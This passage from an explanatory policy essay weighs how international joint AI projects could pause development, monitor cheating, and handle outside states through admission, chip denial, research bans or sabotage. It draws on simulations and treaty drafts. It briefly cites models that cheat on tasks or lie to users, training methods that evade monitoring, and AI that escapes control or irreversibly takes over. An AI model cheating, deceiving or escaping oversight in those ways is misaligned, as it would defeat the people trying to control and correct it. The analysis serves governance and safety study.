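The governments most worried about AI may therefore be the least able to deter cheating by threatening to race. A joint project could make the threat more believable by deciding beforehand what evidence would end the pause and keeping staff and chips ready.

In the game, every finding is also true and public. A critic of AI Futures Project's plan points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. Monitors could therefore raise false alarms. If they did so once every ten years on average, a three-year pause would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, and a side that wrongly believed it had been cheated might restart the race.

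The game has only two players, but a joint project would have more. The nine founders in Forethought's design, for example, could disagree about the evidence or each leave it to the others to respond. Two of them could also cheat together. If a country outside the agreement kept racing, the members would gain less safety from pausing and have less reason to pay for monitoring.

### Cheaper monitoring and safer pauses

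A joint project could make monitoring easier by banning all frontier training outside its own data centers. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by an American government committee in 1946, made the same argument about nuclear energy. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make material for bombs. Inspectors who found a national mine would then know at once that it was illegal, without having to work out whether a legal mine was supplying a weapons program. Plan A lets many companies train advanced models, so its inspectors would have the harder task of checking legal projects for violations.

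The members could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it. Gan estimates that this would make the pause safer and extend the agreement from 18.9 to 25.5 months. The members would still benefit even if checking the safety research made monitoring up to 27% more expensive.

A short pause needs much less monitoring. If it ends before a cheating follower could catch up, the leader stays ahead even without discovering the cheating. In the main example, the pause could last just under 12 months. The leader would lose most of its lead, though, and renewing the pause would make more monitoring necessary again.

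### Spreading the plants among countries

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed spreading the authority's nuclear plants among countries. The committee didn't expect guards to stop a determined host from seizing a plant. But a seizure would be an unmistakable warning to the other countries, which would have similar plants. The host would also need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

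A joint project could spread its data centers in the same way, but it would get less warning after a seizure. A country that seized a nuclear plant still had to make the bombs, whereas a country that seized a working data center could start training almost immediately. Its main handicap would be that it had only some of the project's chips.

The table extends Gan's formula for equal rivals to estimate how much that handicap matters. It assumes that the country already knows everything the project knows, and that it wins if it makes as much progress as the whole project would have made at full speed in the 12 months after the pause began. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in the original model.

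| Share of the project's chips seized | Time to win at the start of the pause | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 months | 7.0 months | 3.9 months |
| Half | 15.3 months | 9.3 months | 5.2 months |
| A quarter | 19.0 months | 12.0 months | 7.0 months |
| One ninth | 24.0 months | 15.9 months | 9.7 months |

Dividing the chips evenly among nine founders would therefore double the warning time at the start and more than double it after two years. The other eight members would keep enough chips to do research at about 94% of the project's full speed. Spreading the data centers would not help against a secret program that used chips the project had never counted.

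The United States would have to give up the most, since it has most of the chips, just as it had all the bombs in 1946. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured Americans that some plants would remain in the United States throughout the transition, leaving the country in a strong position if the plan failed, but this was less reassuring for other countries. Washington took a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations that June. The Soviet Union, which wanted the existing bombs destroyed first, rejected it. Other members of a joint AI project would face a similar risk if most of its data centers stayed in the United States until the last stage.

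### Putting data centers within a rival's reach

Plan A instead places each country's new data centers where its rival can destroy them. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo suggests the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Each country's new chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the other. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since the deal began. Doing so would undo much of the growth that shortens the response window, and it would risk war less than firing missiles at data centers near Washington or Beijing.

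In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own interests. Kokotajlo answers that other countries could take their place, and that many would welcome the jobs and influence. He admits that host countries would gain power over the chips, and that disputes over who could destroy the chips might prevent a deal.

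A more serious problem is that no one might carry out the threat. Forethought points out that in nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops countries from attacking. Here the same fear could stop a victim from destroying a cheat's data centers, because it would lose its own in return. The cheat might also have copied its models and methods elsewhere by then. China would have a further reason to hesitate. Under Plan A, it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but only about a tenth as much if both sides lost their new data centers.

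Kokotajlo wants the threat to be painful to carry out, so that nobody uses it in a dispute over tariffs. He accepts that governments might not carry it out if the cheat had a fairly convincing argument that its AI was safe. He thinks the world would still be better off for having had several years of slower progress.

The response would also have to be extremely fast. Forethought calculates that Plan A would increase the world's computing power about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. A leap to superintelligence that would have taken a year before the deal might then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone checked it.

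Forethought's preferred alternative is to stop building new chips and data centers, and to improve AI slowly through better software. In Gan's model, freezing the number of chips would keep the response window from shrinking. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be happy with this version of the plan, but he warned that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Better software could also leak to a secret program and shorten its catch-up time. A project that stopped both chip production and capability research would avoid that problem, but its members would give up the economic growth that new data centers are expected to bring under Plan A.

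## Choosing between admitting, restricting and deterring outsiders

Outsiders haven't signed the joint project's agreement, so the project can't simply hold them to its rules. It can pay them to stop frontier training, deny them the chips for it, or threaten to wreck any attempt. Each option affects how well the others work.

### Admitting outsiders, or paying those who stay out

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the terms of membership in Intelsat, the satellite organization that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded in 1964. Members invested capital and paid for what they used. They got satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and the right to run their own ground stations. Their companies got contracts in proportion to investment,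 provided they matched competitors on price and quality. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology and negotiated instead.

Intelsat covered every continent by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade. The Soviet Union launched a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. New agreements in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and made regional systems easier to set up. Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones such as Europe's Eutelsat in the 1980s, and fiber-optic cables in the 1990s. Its members privatized it in 2001.

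A decade without a serious competitor would be long enough for most of the pauses considered so far. But an AI project that shared its inventions as freely as Intelsat did would help its future competitors, and even a small competitor could be dangerous, unlike Intelsat's competitors Eutelsat and Intersputnik.

Forethought's AI version offers non-members less knowledge but more money. Countries that stopped frontier training would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade AI products, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share 10% of the project's equity, with half divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population.

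The offer is least attractive to the outsiders most able to race. If the project were worth $10 trillion and every country except the nine founders qualified, each qualifying country would get about $2.7 billion plus $67 per inhabitant, which is a large sum for a small, poor country. The United Arab Emirates would get about $3.5 billion, less than a tenth of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center. China would get about $97 billion, while American companies spend hundreds of billions on data centers.

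Joining wouldn't help China much either. New members could buy up to 23% of the equity, but the founders, with 67%, could outvote them even on major decisions. The promise about sovereignty is also hard to believe when only the founders hold the kill switches. Early benefits, such as model access, would be more convincing than dividends after AGI, but model access also makes distillation easier.

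### Denying chips and the machines that make them

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, would have members refuse by default to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Members could sell chips to one another under tracking, but selling chipmaking equipment, even to another member, would need the governing council's unanimous consent. Chips last only a few years, but a country that joined, built a chip industry and then left could supply itself for much longer.

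Non-members could still rent chips inside member countries, where inspectors would check how the chips were used. The draft mentions banning rentals too if necessary. Allowing them is probably the better default, since renting gives an outsider most of the ordinary benefits of AI but leaves it with no chips if relations break down. MIRI would also ban imports of AI services from non-members, so that companies with lower safety costs couldn't undercut those inside the agreement.

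Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement relies on chips going out of date so quickly that stockpiling is futile. That is true for an outsider trying to keep up with a project that is still racing, but if the project has paused, old chips remain useful until they break. Belfield also expects denying chips to outsiders to encourage smuggling, more efficient algorithms and home-grown chip industries, to seem unfair to states such as Saudi Arabia, and to antagonize China. In 2024 Belfield thought smuggling was fairly insignificant, but Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute.

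### What the Montreal Protocol achieved

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a tested example of cutting off trade with non-members. Its trade rules, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) as *Article 4*, required members to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. A non-member could keep trading if it supplied data and a meeting of the members found that it fully complied. This exemption closely resembles Forethought's "good standing", and UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists a decision applying it to Colombia.

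Another rule gave exporters a reason to recruit non-members. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that from 1993, chemicals sold to non-members counted toward the exporting country's consumption limit. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply. A member that refused a later amendment counted as a non-member for the chemicals the amendment covered. An AI project will have to lower its training limits as algorithms improve, and a similar rule would pressure members to accept each new limit.

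By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade, according to Dugoua (2021). In 2009 the protocol became the first environmental treaty that every country had ratified. De Anzizu (2023), in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits this to the protocol's rules on trade with non-parties.

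The trade rules only partly explain why countries joined. China and India joined only after rich countries had agreed to help pay for the switch to other chemicals. DuPont, the largest American producer, had also announced in 1986 that substitutes could be on sale within five years. Brack reports that the negotiators later disagreed about the purpose of the trade rules. Some had mainly wanted more countries to join, while others had wanted to stop the industry from moving abroad.

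Chips would be a harder case than the CFCs restricted under the Montreal Protocol. Countries that couldn't buy CFCs could buy substitutes, and they gained little by staying outside the treaty. AI chips have no comparable substitute, and a country might hope to gain a military advantage by building AI alone. The protocol also took 22 years to reach universal membership.

De Anzizu describes how wildlife dealers evaded CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, by sending forbidden goods through non-member countries to make them look legal. Chip controls would have the same loophole. CITES members responded by accepting permits only from countries that had registered their issuing authorities with the treaty's secretariat. De Anzizu also advises that restrictions on non-members should match the rules among members, because world trade law forbids discrimination. By that standard, it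 would be hard to defend denying chips to a country that obeyed all the project's limits.

### Banning dangerous research

Denying outsiders chips achieves less as algorithms improve, so MIRI's draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training methods that evade monitoring. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work, even abroad. The ban would still apply to researchers who moved to a non-member country, and MIRI wants those who break it to risk arrest.

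Teaching and publishing are speech, and American courts rarely let the government block publication in advance. The draft's main precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out. Whether that is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research would be even harder to keep secret, because far more people understand it and most of it has ordinary uses. Refusing to fund dangerous experiments would raise fewer legal problems than banning papers.

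Restrictions would also be hard to enforce. MIRI admits it has no settled definition of restricted research. It also cites early evidence that developers tested about two thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s, so chip controls alone would miss most such work.

An imperfect ban could still help a lot. MIRI's rough guess is that algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its present speed if the top 500 researchers stopped. Waiting times would then triple. The outsider with 10,000 chips would wait 5.7 years instead of 1.9 at the tenfold rate, provided it depended on those researchers' results. But the guess depends on people driving the research, and AI is doing more of it every month, so a ban that controls only people will slow progress less and less.

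### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country close to dominating others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. Rivals would begin by spying, and could then secretly corrupt training runs, openly attack data centers or their power supply with malware, bomb them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The defender could do little, because a data center above ground can't survive hypersonic missiles and one deep underground would take three to five times as long to build. On this view, a shared understanding of the situation is enough for deterrence, even without a treaty.

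Hendrycks and colleagues reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because they expect China would detect it and try to stop it. If they are right, a joint project is also a target. A US-led coalition that raced ahead early, as Forethought proposes, would give China much the same reason to attack unless China accepted the invitation to join.

Sabotage also deters poorly when nobody can tell that it happened, because the project is delayed but its owner doesn't learn that racing brings punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues want every government to know that its rivals are ready to attack, so that nobody misreads an attack. Yet they also recommend cyberattacks that leave few signs, which are possible because training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons. A team whose run fails mysteriously may start again, or its government may blame the wrong country.

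MIRI's draft agreement would require attackers to publish a statement naming what they had targeted and what would make them stop. The statement would remove doubt about who was responsible, but a government attacked openly will find it harder not to retaliate. Members would agree not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but non-members, some of which have nuclear weapons, have made no such promise.

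The evidence to justify an attack would often be weak too, since a forbidden training run looks much like a legal one from outside. Suppose 2% of large foreign AI projects are breaking the limits, and intelligence agencies correctly identify 80% of those but wrongly accuse 5% of the rest. Only about a quarter of the accused projects would be guilty. Inspections could greatly increase that share, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to demand them under threat of sabotage.

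History suggests that sabotage delays a program but doesn't end it. The Stuxnet malware, reportedly American and Israeli, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but both countries were bombing Iran's nuclear sites 15 years later. Sanctions alone have a worse record, since North Korea built nuclear weapons despite them. Delay might be enough for a joint project that needs only two or three more years, but the project would still have to find the outside program, and find it again after each attack.

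### How the responses affect one another

Admitting China would probably gain a joint project more time than any restriction on China would. MIRI's draft estimates that if only the US halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, whereas if both countries halted, anyone else would need perhaps a couple of years. By the earlier estimate, controls that halved China's research compute would raise its catch-up time only from 8.7 months to 11, and they might gain no time if they provoked Beijing.

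Admitting a new member risks letting it learn the project's methods and then leave. Suppose admitting China gains 24 months if it keeps its word and nothing if it doesn't, while excluding it and imposing controls gains 11. Admission then gains more time on average if the chance that China keeps its word is above about 46%. If the controls provoke Beijing and gain only 8.7 months, that threshold falls to about 36%. These numbers are rough, and a project that couldn't survive China breaking its word should require a higher chance.

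The project could also improve its terms for admitting China by sharing less. China could accept limits and inspections in return for rented computing and a real vote, without seeing the project's best algorithms. This would be closer to Plan A than to a full merger, and it would give up some of the savings of working together.

Restrictions and threats also make outsiders harder to watch. A country that can't buy chips openly will smuggle them or make its own, and neither kind appears in the sales records that inspectors rely on. A country that fears sabotage will scatter its data centers or bury them. The project should therefore make its offer first and keep it open, as the Montreal Protocol did, and use restrictions and threats on those who refuse. But it should control chipmaking equipment from the start, because a chip industry is very hard to take away once a country has one.

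The table applies this to each kind of outsider. Sabotage is not the main response to any of them, because it works best against weak states, which chip denial already slows.

| Outsider | Main response | If that isn't enough | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival great power | Admit it, with inspections and a real vote but limited access to algorithms | Deny chips and chipmaking equipment while keeping the offer open | It learns the project's methods and leaves, or refuses and speeds up |
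| Mid-sized state | Offer membership, or money and rented computing for staying under the limits | Stop selling it chips | It buys enough chips before the rules begin, or joins a rival bloc |
| Sanctioned state | Deny chips, with an offer of benefits if it accepts inspections | Sabotage, on strong evidence | Smuggled chips become sufficient as algorithms improve |
| Open-weight developer | Admit its home country and cap what it may publish | Deny it chips and rented computing | It publishes one model above the cap, which nobody can recall |
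| Relocated company or team | Make chip sales to the host conditional on a ban, and offer the researchers jobs | Prosecute members' citizens who help it | The host already has a large cluster |
| Secret program in a member state | Inspect, reward informants and threaten to resume development | Expel the member and cut off its chips | Inspectors find it too late |
| Secret program in a non-member state | Deny chips and gather intelligence | Demand inspections, then consider sabotage | Nobody finds it, or the attack hits a legal project |

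## Deciding how much caution the lead allows

Some outsiders will keep advancing whatever a joint project offers or threatens, so its members have to decide how much of their lead to use for safety work. Formal models of technology races help explain why close rivals take risks. How many months a project can use is a separate question that depends on how long safety work takes and how soon the nearest outsider would catch up.

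### How racing teams trade safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which stands for its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

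A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the enmity between the teams, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader settles on

safety = lead in capability / enmity,

up to the maximum of 1. At that level, the runner-up would have to drop so many precautions to win that it would do no better than by letting the leader finish. A leader that is 0.5 ahead takes half of the possible precautions at an enmity of 1, but all of them at an enmity of 0.5.

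The table applies the paper's formulas to capabilities that range from 0 to 3, so the largest possible difference in capability between teams is three times what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if teams know no one's capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
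| 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams into joint projects, and the table supports this as long as enmity stays the same. When everyone's capability is known, merging five bitterly hostile developers into two lowers the risk from 54% to 30%. But if five moderately hostile developers merge into two bitterly hostile blocs, the risk falls only from 33% to 30%. A Western project that badly frightened China could therefore lose most of the benefit of merging.

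Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in every row. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead doesn't know whether dropping precautions would help it, so it drops fewer. (At lower capability ranges and low enmity, it can be safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only about itself.)

### When a small lead decides the race

In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A number called decisiveness determines how much a lead in score improves the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 95% at a decisiveness of 6.

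More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because dropping a precaution raises the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed and success looked achievable. The United States then greatly increased spending and went ahead with the first test even though some of its physicists still worried about igniting the atmosphere. Pausing an AI project may likewise be hardest when its developers can see how to finish.

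Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. When states learn each other's capabilities, some find they are far apart and feel less pressure to race, while others find they are close and drop their precautions. In the paper's main example, the second effect is larger only when decisiveness is above about 6. A project with a long lead therefore has good reason to prove it to its members and rivals, but proving that the race is nearly tied could make everyone less careful.

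Both models first assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous. Each side's own precautions then protect it less, so it takes fewer of them. If the two sides contribute equally to the danger and enmity is 0.9, safety is up to 45% lower under their formula for states that know neither their own capability nor their rival's.

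A long lead might not keep a hostile laggard from taking risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of risky technologies, finds that a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. But when hostility is high, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap increases the risk in that model. A project that stays far ahead of an enemy by humiliating it may therefore be less safe than its lead suggests.

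### How much time safety needs

AI Futures Project gives the shortest serious estimate, based on what the United States could do alone. In its worked example, developers at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. Racing through that period carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. If independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40% and China would not get ahead. Development would take at most about a year longer. The cap would be roughly 1% a month for each company, which AI Futures Project itself calls enormously high.

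If the example is right, a year therefore helps a great deal, but 40% is still a terrible risk. Gan's simulations, described below, support a pause of one to three years. If two rival countries both pause and keep doing safety research, the risk is 27% after a 12-month pause, 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. A fourth year lowers it only to 1.5%.

Plan A allows more time, including its five-year pause, because it has more goals. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo wants to use the decade of slower development to make AI safe, spread its benefits and prevent a few people from gaining unprecedented power. The case against waiting longer, which hardlyworking1 explains in *Executive summary*, is that a complete halt would probably collapse within years or decades and restart the race, perhaps in worse circumstances. Every extra year would also give a secret program more time.

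MIRI expects safety to take longer, potentially decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives three main reasons. Training sets billions or trillions of weights automatically, and nobody can read a model's goals from them or edit them by hand. Developers also haven't solved far easier problems, such as stopping models from cheating on tasks or lying to users. And the hardest problems may appear only once AI is too capable for people to recover from a mistake, in which case developers couldn't learn by trial and error.

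Some people discussing AI Futures Project's plan want decades for another reason. One thinks people may be further from understanding how to align AI than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, and would use the time to make people more intelligent. One of the plan's authors replied that raising the whole world's intelligence would be almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60.

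Much of this disagreement is about how fast safety research reduces risk. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts all later danger to about 36% of what it would have been. If a project also moves the computing power it used for capability research into safety, it learns about 2.2 times as fast. The table shows how long it would take to reduce a 75% risk to two lower levels, ignoring any danger during the pause itself.

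| Speed of safety research | Time to reach 10% risk | Time to reach 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's model, with research compute moved into safety | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Gan's normal rate | 2.5 years | 4.8 years |
| A quarter of the normal rate | 10 years | 19 years |

Someone who thinks safety research is a quarter as productive as the model assumes should therefore want about as much time as MIRI does. Nobody has measured that productivity. Gan set the normal rate so that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, as in AI Futures Project's example. Because the simulations build on that group's judgment, they can't confirm it.

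The table also assumes that researchers keep learning at the same rate however long they wait. MIRI's third reason casts doubt on this, because researchers studying today's models might learn little about problems that only stronger models have. AI Futures Project would save most of the delay for late in development, when AIs could do much of the safety research. That is a good reason to pause late, but the AIs would also be more dangerous by then, as would those of any outsider that caught up.

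### Gan's catastrophe probabilities

Gan simulates a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. In the simulations, using a capable model and training a stronger one are both dangerous. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers, but the follower gains it at only half the leader's full-speed rate.

The table shows the chance of a global catastrophe under different policies. In the middle column, the first country to develop AI that beats human scientists in every field also ends the danger from the other country. In the last column, both countries continue until each has developed such AI.

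| Policy | First to finish ends the danger | Both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and puts its research compute into safety | 29% | 94% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and puts all its compute into serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader uses 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader keeps its monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
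| Leader does AI research only with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Both countries pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

A pause helps mainly because of the safety research done during it. A leader that spends the pause serving customers lowers the risk only from 80% to 71% and loses its lead.

The results for the risk ceiling and the use of older models are surprising because both policies make the leader safer. Without a follower, the leader's risk would fall from 75% to 65% with the ceiling and to 68% with older models. But both policies slow the leader most in the last stretch, when its AI is already very capable and every extra month is dangerous. The follower keeps racing and almost catches up, so for a while two countries have dangerous AI. The follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47 with the ceiling and to 36 with older models.

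AI Futures Project recommends versions of both policies, so this result challenges its proposals for the United States. It could answer that the government would loosen the rules if China got close, which Gan's leader doesn't do. The result is still a good reason for a joint project that has a racing rival to pause early or spread its caution evenly. Slowing down late makes more sense if the rival has agreed to slow down too.

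The assumption about who ends the danger matters more than almost any policy. Gan says that the middle column depends on something like a defensive intervention by whoever finishes first. A joint project would have to use its AI to stop every other dangerous program or make it harmless. Its members might not agree to that, and outsiders might see it as conquest.

If the project can't or won't do this, a 12-month pause by the leader alone leaves the risk at 94%. The most promising remedy in the simulations is sharing safety research. The risk falls to 62% if the follower does safety research as productively as the leader normally does, and to 47% if the follower instead keeps its own slower program and adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A project that keeps its capability methods secret should therefore publish as much safety work as it can, though some of that work would also help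 outsiders build stronger AI.

These percentages describe one scenario and are too uncertain to use as forecasts. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18, racing carries an 87% risk and the leader's best pause only lowers it to 49%, even if the first to finish ends the danger. The ranking of policies could also change if safety research works differently than Gan assumes. The finding that a slow leader can share the most dangerous period with a racing follower is more reliable, because it depends mostly on the order of events.

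### A rule for the length of a pause

A project can estimate the longest pause it can afford with a simple rule:

affordable pause = shortest time any dangerous outsider needs to reach the paused level − time to restart.

An outsider is dangerous if it would do serious harm with AI at the paused level or keep developing AI past that level. A secret program inside a member state may already have copied the paused model, so the relevant time is how long it needs to gain a decisive advantage.

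The examples below assume that restarting takes two months, the longest delay Gan considers. Those that estimate a training run from scratch also assume that reaching the paused level takes 10^28 FLOP with today's methods and that chips run at 40% utilization. Their time estimates include the run itself. The other inputs depend on the project's membership.

Belfield and Forethought propose a joint project that includes allies but not China. Estimates of how long outsiders would need to catch up with such a project range from 93 days to about a year. The shortest assumes that open-weight developers would need as long as their recent lag, and that they wouldn't slow down as copying became less useful. The middle estimate is 8.7 months, which assumes that China is six months behind and has a tenth of the American compute. The longest is AI Futures Project's judgment of how long China would need.

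**The United States and China, with others outside.** MIRI guesses in its draft agreement that the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. The other two estimates are for a bloc with 79,000 H100-equivalents, the total in known clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States. If the compute needed for training fell by two-thirds each year, the bloc could train a model at the paused level from scratch in 3.1 years.

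The bloc could also start from Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, which is 93 days behind. Suppose leading developers made those 93 days of progress with as many chips as Colossus 2 holds. The bloc has about a fifteenth as many, so by the square-root rule it would need almost four times as long, or about 12 months.

If nearly all states join, the nearest open outsider is a small state with 10,000 H100-equivalents. It would need 2.7 years to reach superintelligence if compute requirements fell tenfold a year, and 6.7 years if a ban on dangerous research cut the pace of progress to a third. The shortest estimate, about 16 months, is for a secret program in a member state with 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents, Plan A's median for China in 2029. It assumes the pause began when only two months of full-speed research remained before superintelligence.

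| Membership | Assumption | Time the outsider needs | Affordable pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies without China | Open models close their 93-day lag | 3 months | 1 month |
| | China has a tenth of American compute | 8.7 months | 6.7 months |
| | AI Futures Project's estimate for China | 12 months | 10 months |
| US and China | A bloc builds on Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12 months | 10 months |
| | MIRI's estimate for the next developer | 24 months | 22 months |
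| | The same bloc starts from scratch | 37 months | 35 months |
| Nearly all states | A secret program needs only two months of full-speed progress | 16 months | 14 months |
| | A small state benefits from tenfold progress | 32 months | 30 months |
| | A research ban cuts that progress to a third | 80 months | 78 months |

On the middle estimates, including China adds about 15 months to the pause that the lead allows, and including nearly everyone else adds another eight. The allies' lead would be too short for even the year in AI Futures Project's example. The United States and China together would have almost enough lead for the 24-month pause that Gan simulates. Plan A's five years would be possible only on the most favorable estimate for a nearly universal agreement.

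None of the nine estimates allows decades of caution. An agreement that lasted that long would have to keep delaying the date when outsiders could catch up, by denying them chips, restricting research or attacking their projects. MIRI's draft agreement provides for all three, so it doesn't rely on the initial lead alone.

A project shouldn't plan on the average of its estimates. The allies' average is about six months, which would be five months too long if the shortest estimate were right. A safer plan would be to start with a short pause and renew it monthly as long as tests of outsiders' best models showed enough of a gap. Tests can't rule out a hidden program, so the members would also need the monitoring described earlier, and they would need to update their estimates as chips accumulated.

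Restarting also takes preparation. If the members first had to give the four months' notice that Finke recommends, on top of two months to restart, the allies' middle estimate would fall from 6.7 months to 2.7. On the shortest estimate, they would have no time to pause.

The rule gives the maximum length of a pause. A project that paused for that long would restart with almost no lead, though it would keep its advantage in chips and researchers. It would then have to move at least as fast as its rival's own research. If it also wanted to go slowly after restarting, it would have to end the pause sooner.

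### If an outsider gets ahead for a while

The rule may be too strict in treating being overtaken as a disaster. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, a follower that keeps advancing overtakes the leader but then has nothing left to copy, so the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6.

Some scholars doubt that even superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents from superintelligence. They also cite others who think espionage would soon erase any lead. If these scholars are right, a project with ten times as many chips as its nearest outside rival could pause for longer than the rule allows.

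An outsider that leads only temporarily can still do permanent damage. It could use the lead to sabotage the project before the restart, and its AI could escape control even if the outsider never wins the race. Rendall and colleagues also point out that governments may attack early in a crisis because they fear a rival's decisive advantage, even if that fear is mistaken.

The fast restart is itself a problem. In that simulation, the leader's compute grows 64-fold during the pause, so it then makes 18 months' worth of full-speed progress in 3.6 months. It has three more years of safety knowledge by then, but its staff and inspectors would have a fifth of the time to notice that something was wrong. A project could reasonably accept briefly losing its lead to a weak outsider that it was watching closely, but it shouldn't plan on losing it to a great power, even briefly.

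### When fear of outsiders is exaggerated

The rule is only as reliable as the estimates that go into it, and people who want to hurry can choose alarming ones. Rogelberg's report that China has nearly erased the American lead implies that an allied project could not pause at all. CAISI's figure of eight months, with the same assumption about compute as before, implies that it could pause for more than nine months. An official who quotes only one of these estimates has largely decided how long the project can pause.

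Governments have overestimated their rivals before. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. Soviet leaders encouraged that belief, hoping to discourage the United States from competing, but it had the opposite effect. American officials learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had 40. Fear of a German atomic bomb also helped drive the American effort to build one, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

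Critics see the same pattern in AI. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's confidence on this subject to religious dogma that ignores contrary evidence. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services, not to build AGI. The criticism is fair where Anthropic guesses at Beijing's intentions. It is weaker against the claim that China could catch up, because a government that doesn't want AGI today could change its mind during a long pause.

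Precautions taken out of fear can also make rivals more fearful. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one country regards as reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. If the project kept chips and staff ready to restart, as the rule requires, Beijing might think it was preparing to race. The project could reduce that suspicion by letting outsiders inspect those preparations and by announcing what evidence would make it restart.

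The members should agree on the inputs before a pause begins, and have people who would gain nothing from a faster pace estimate them. Anyone who later wanted to end the pause would then have to say which number was wrong and show the evidence. Better information might not stop a buildup that was already under way. Four years after American officials learned that the missile gap was imaginary, the United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles.
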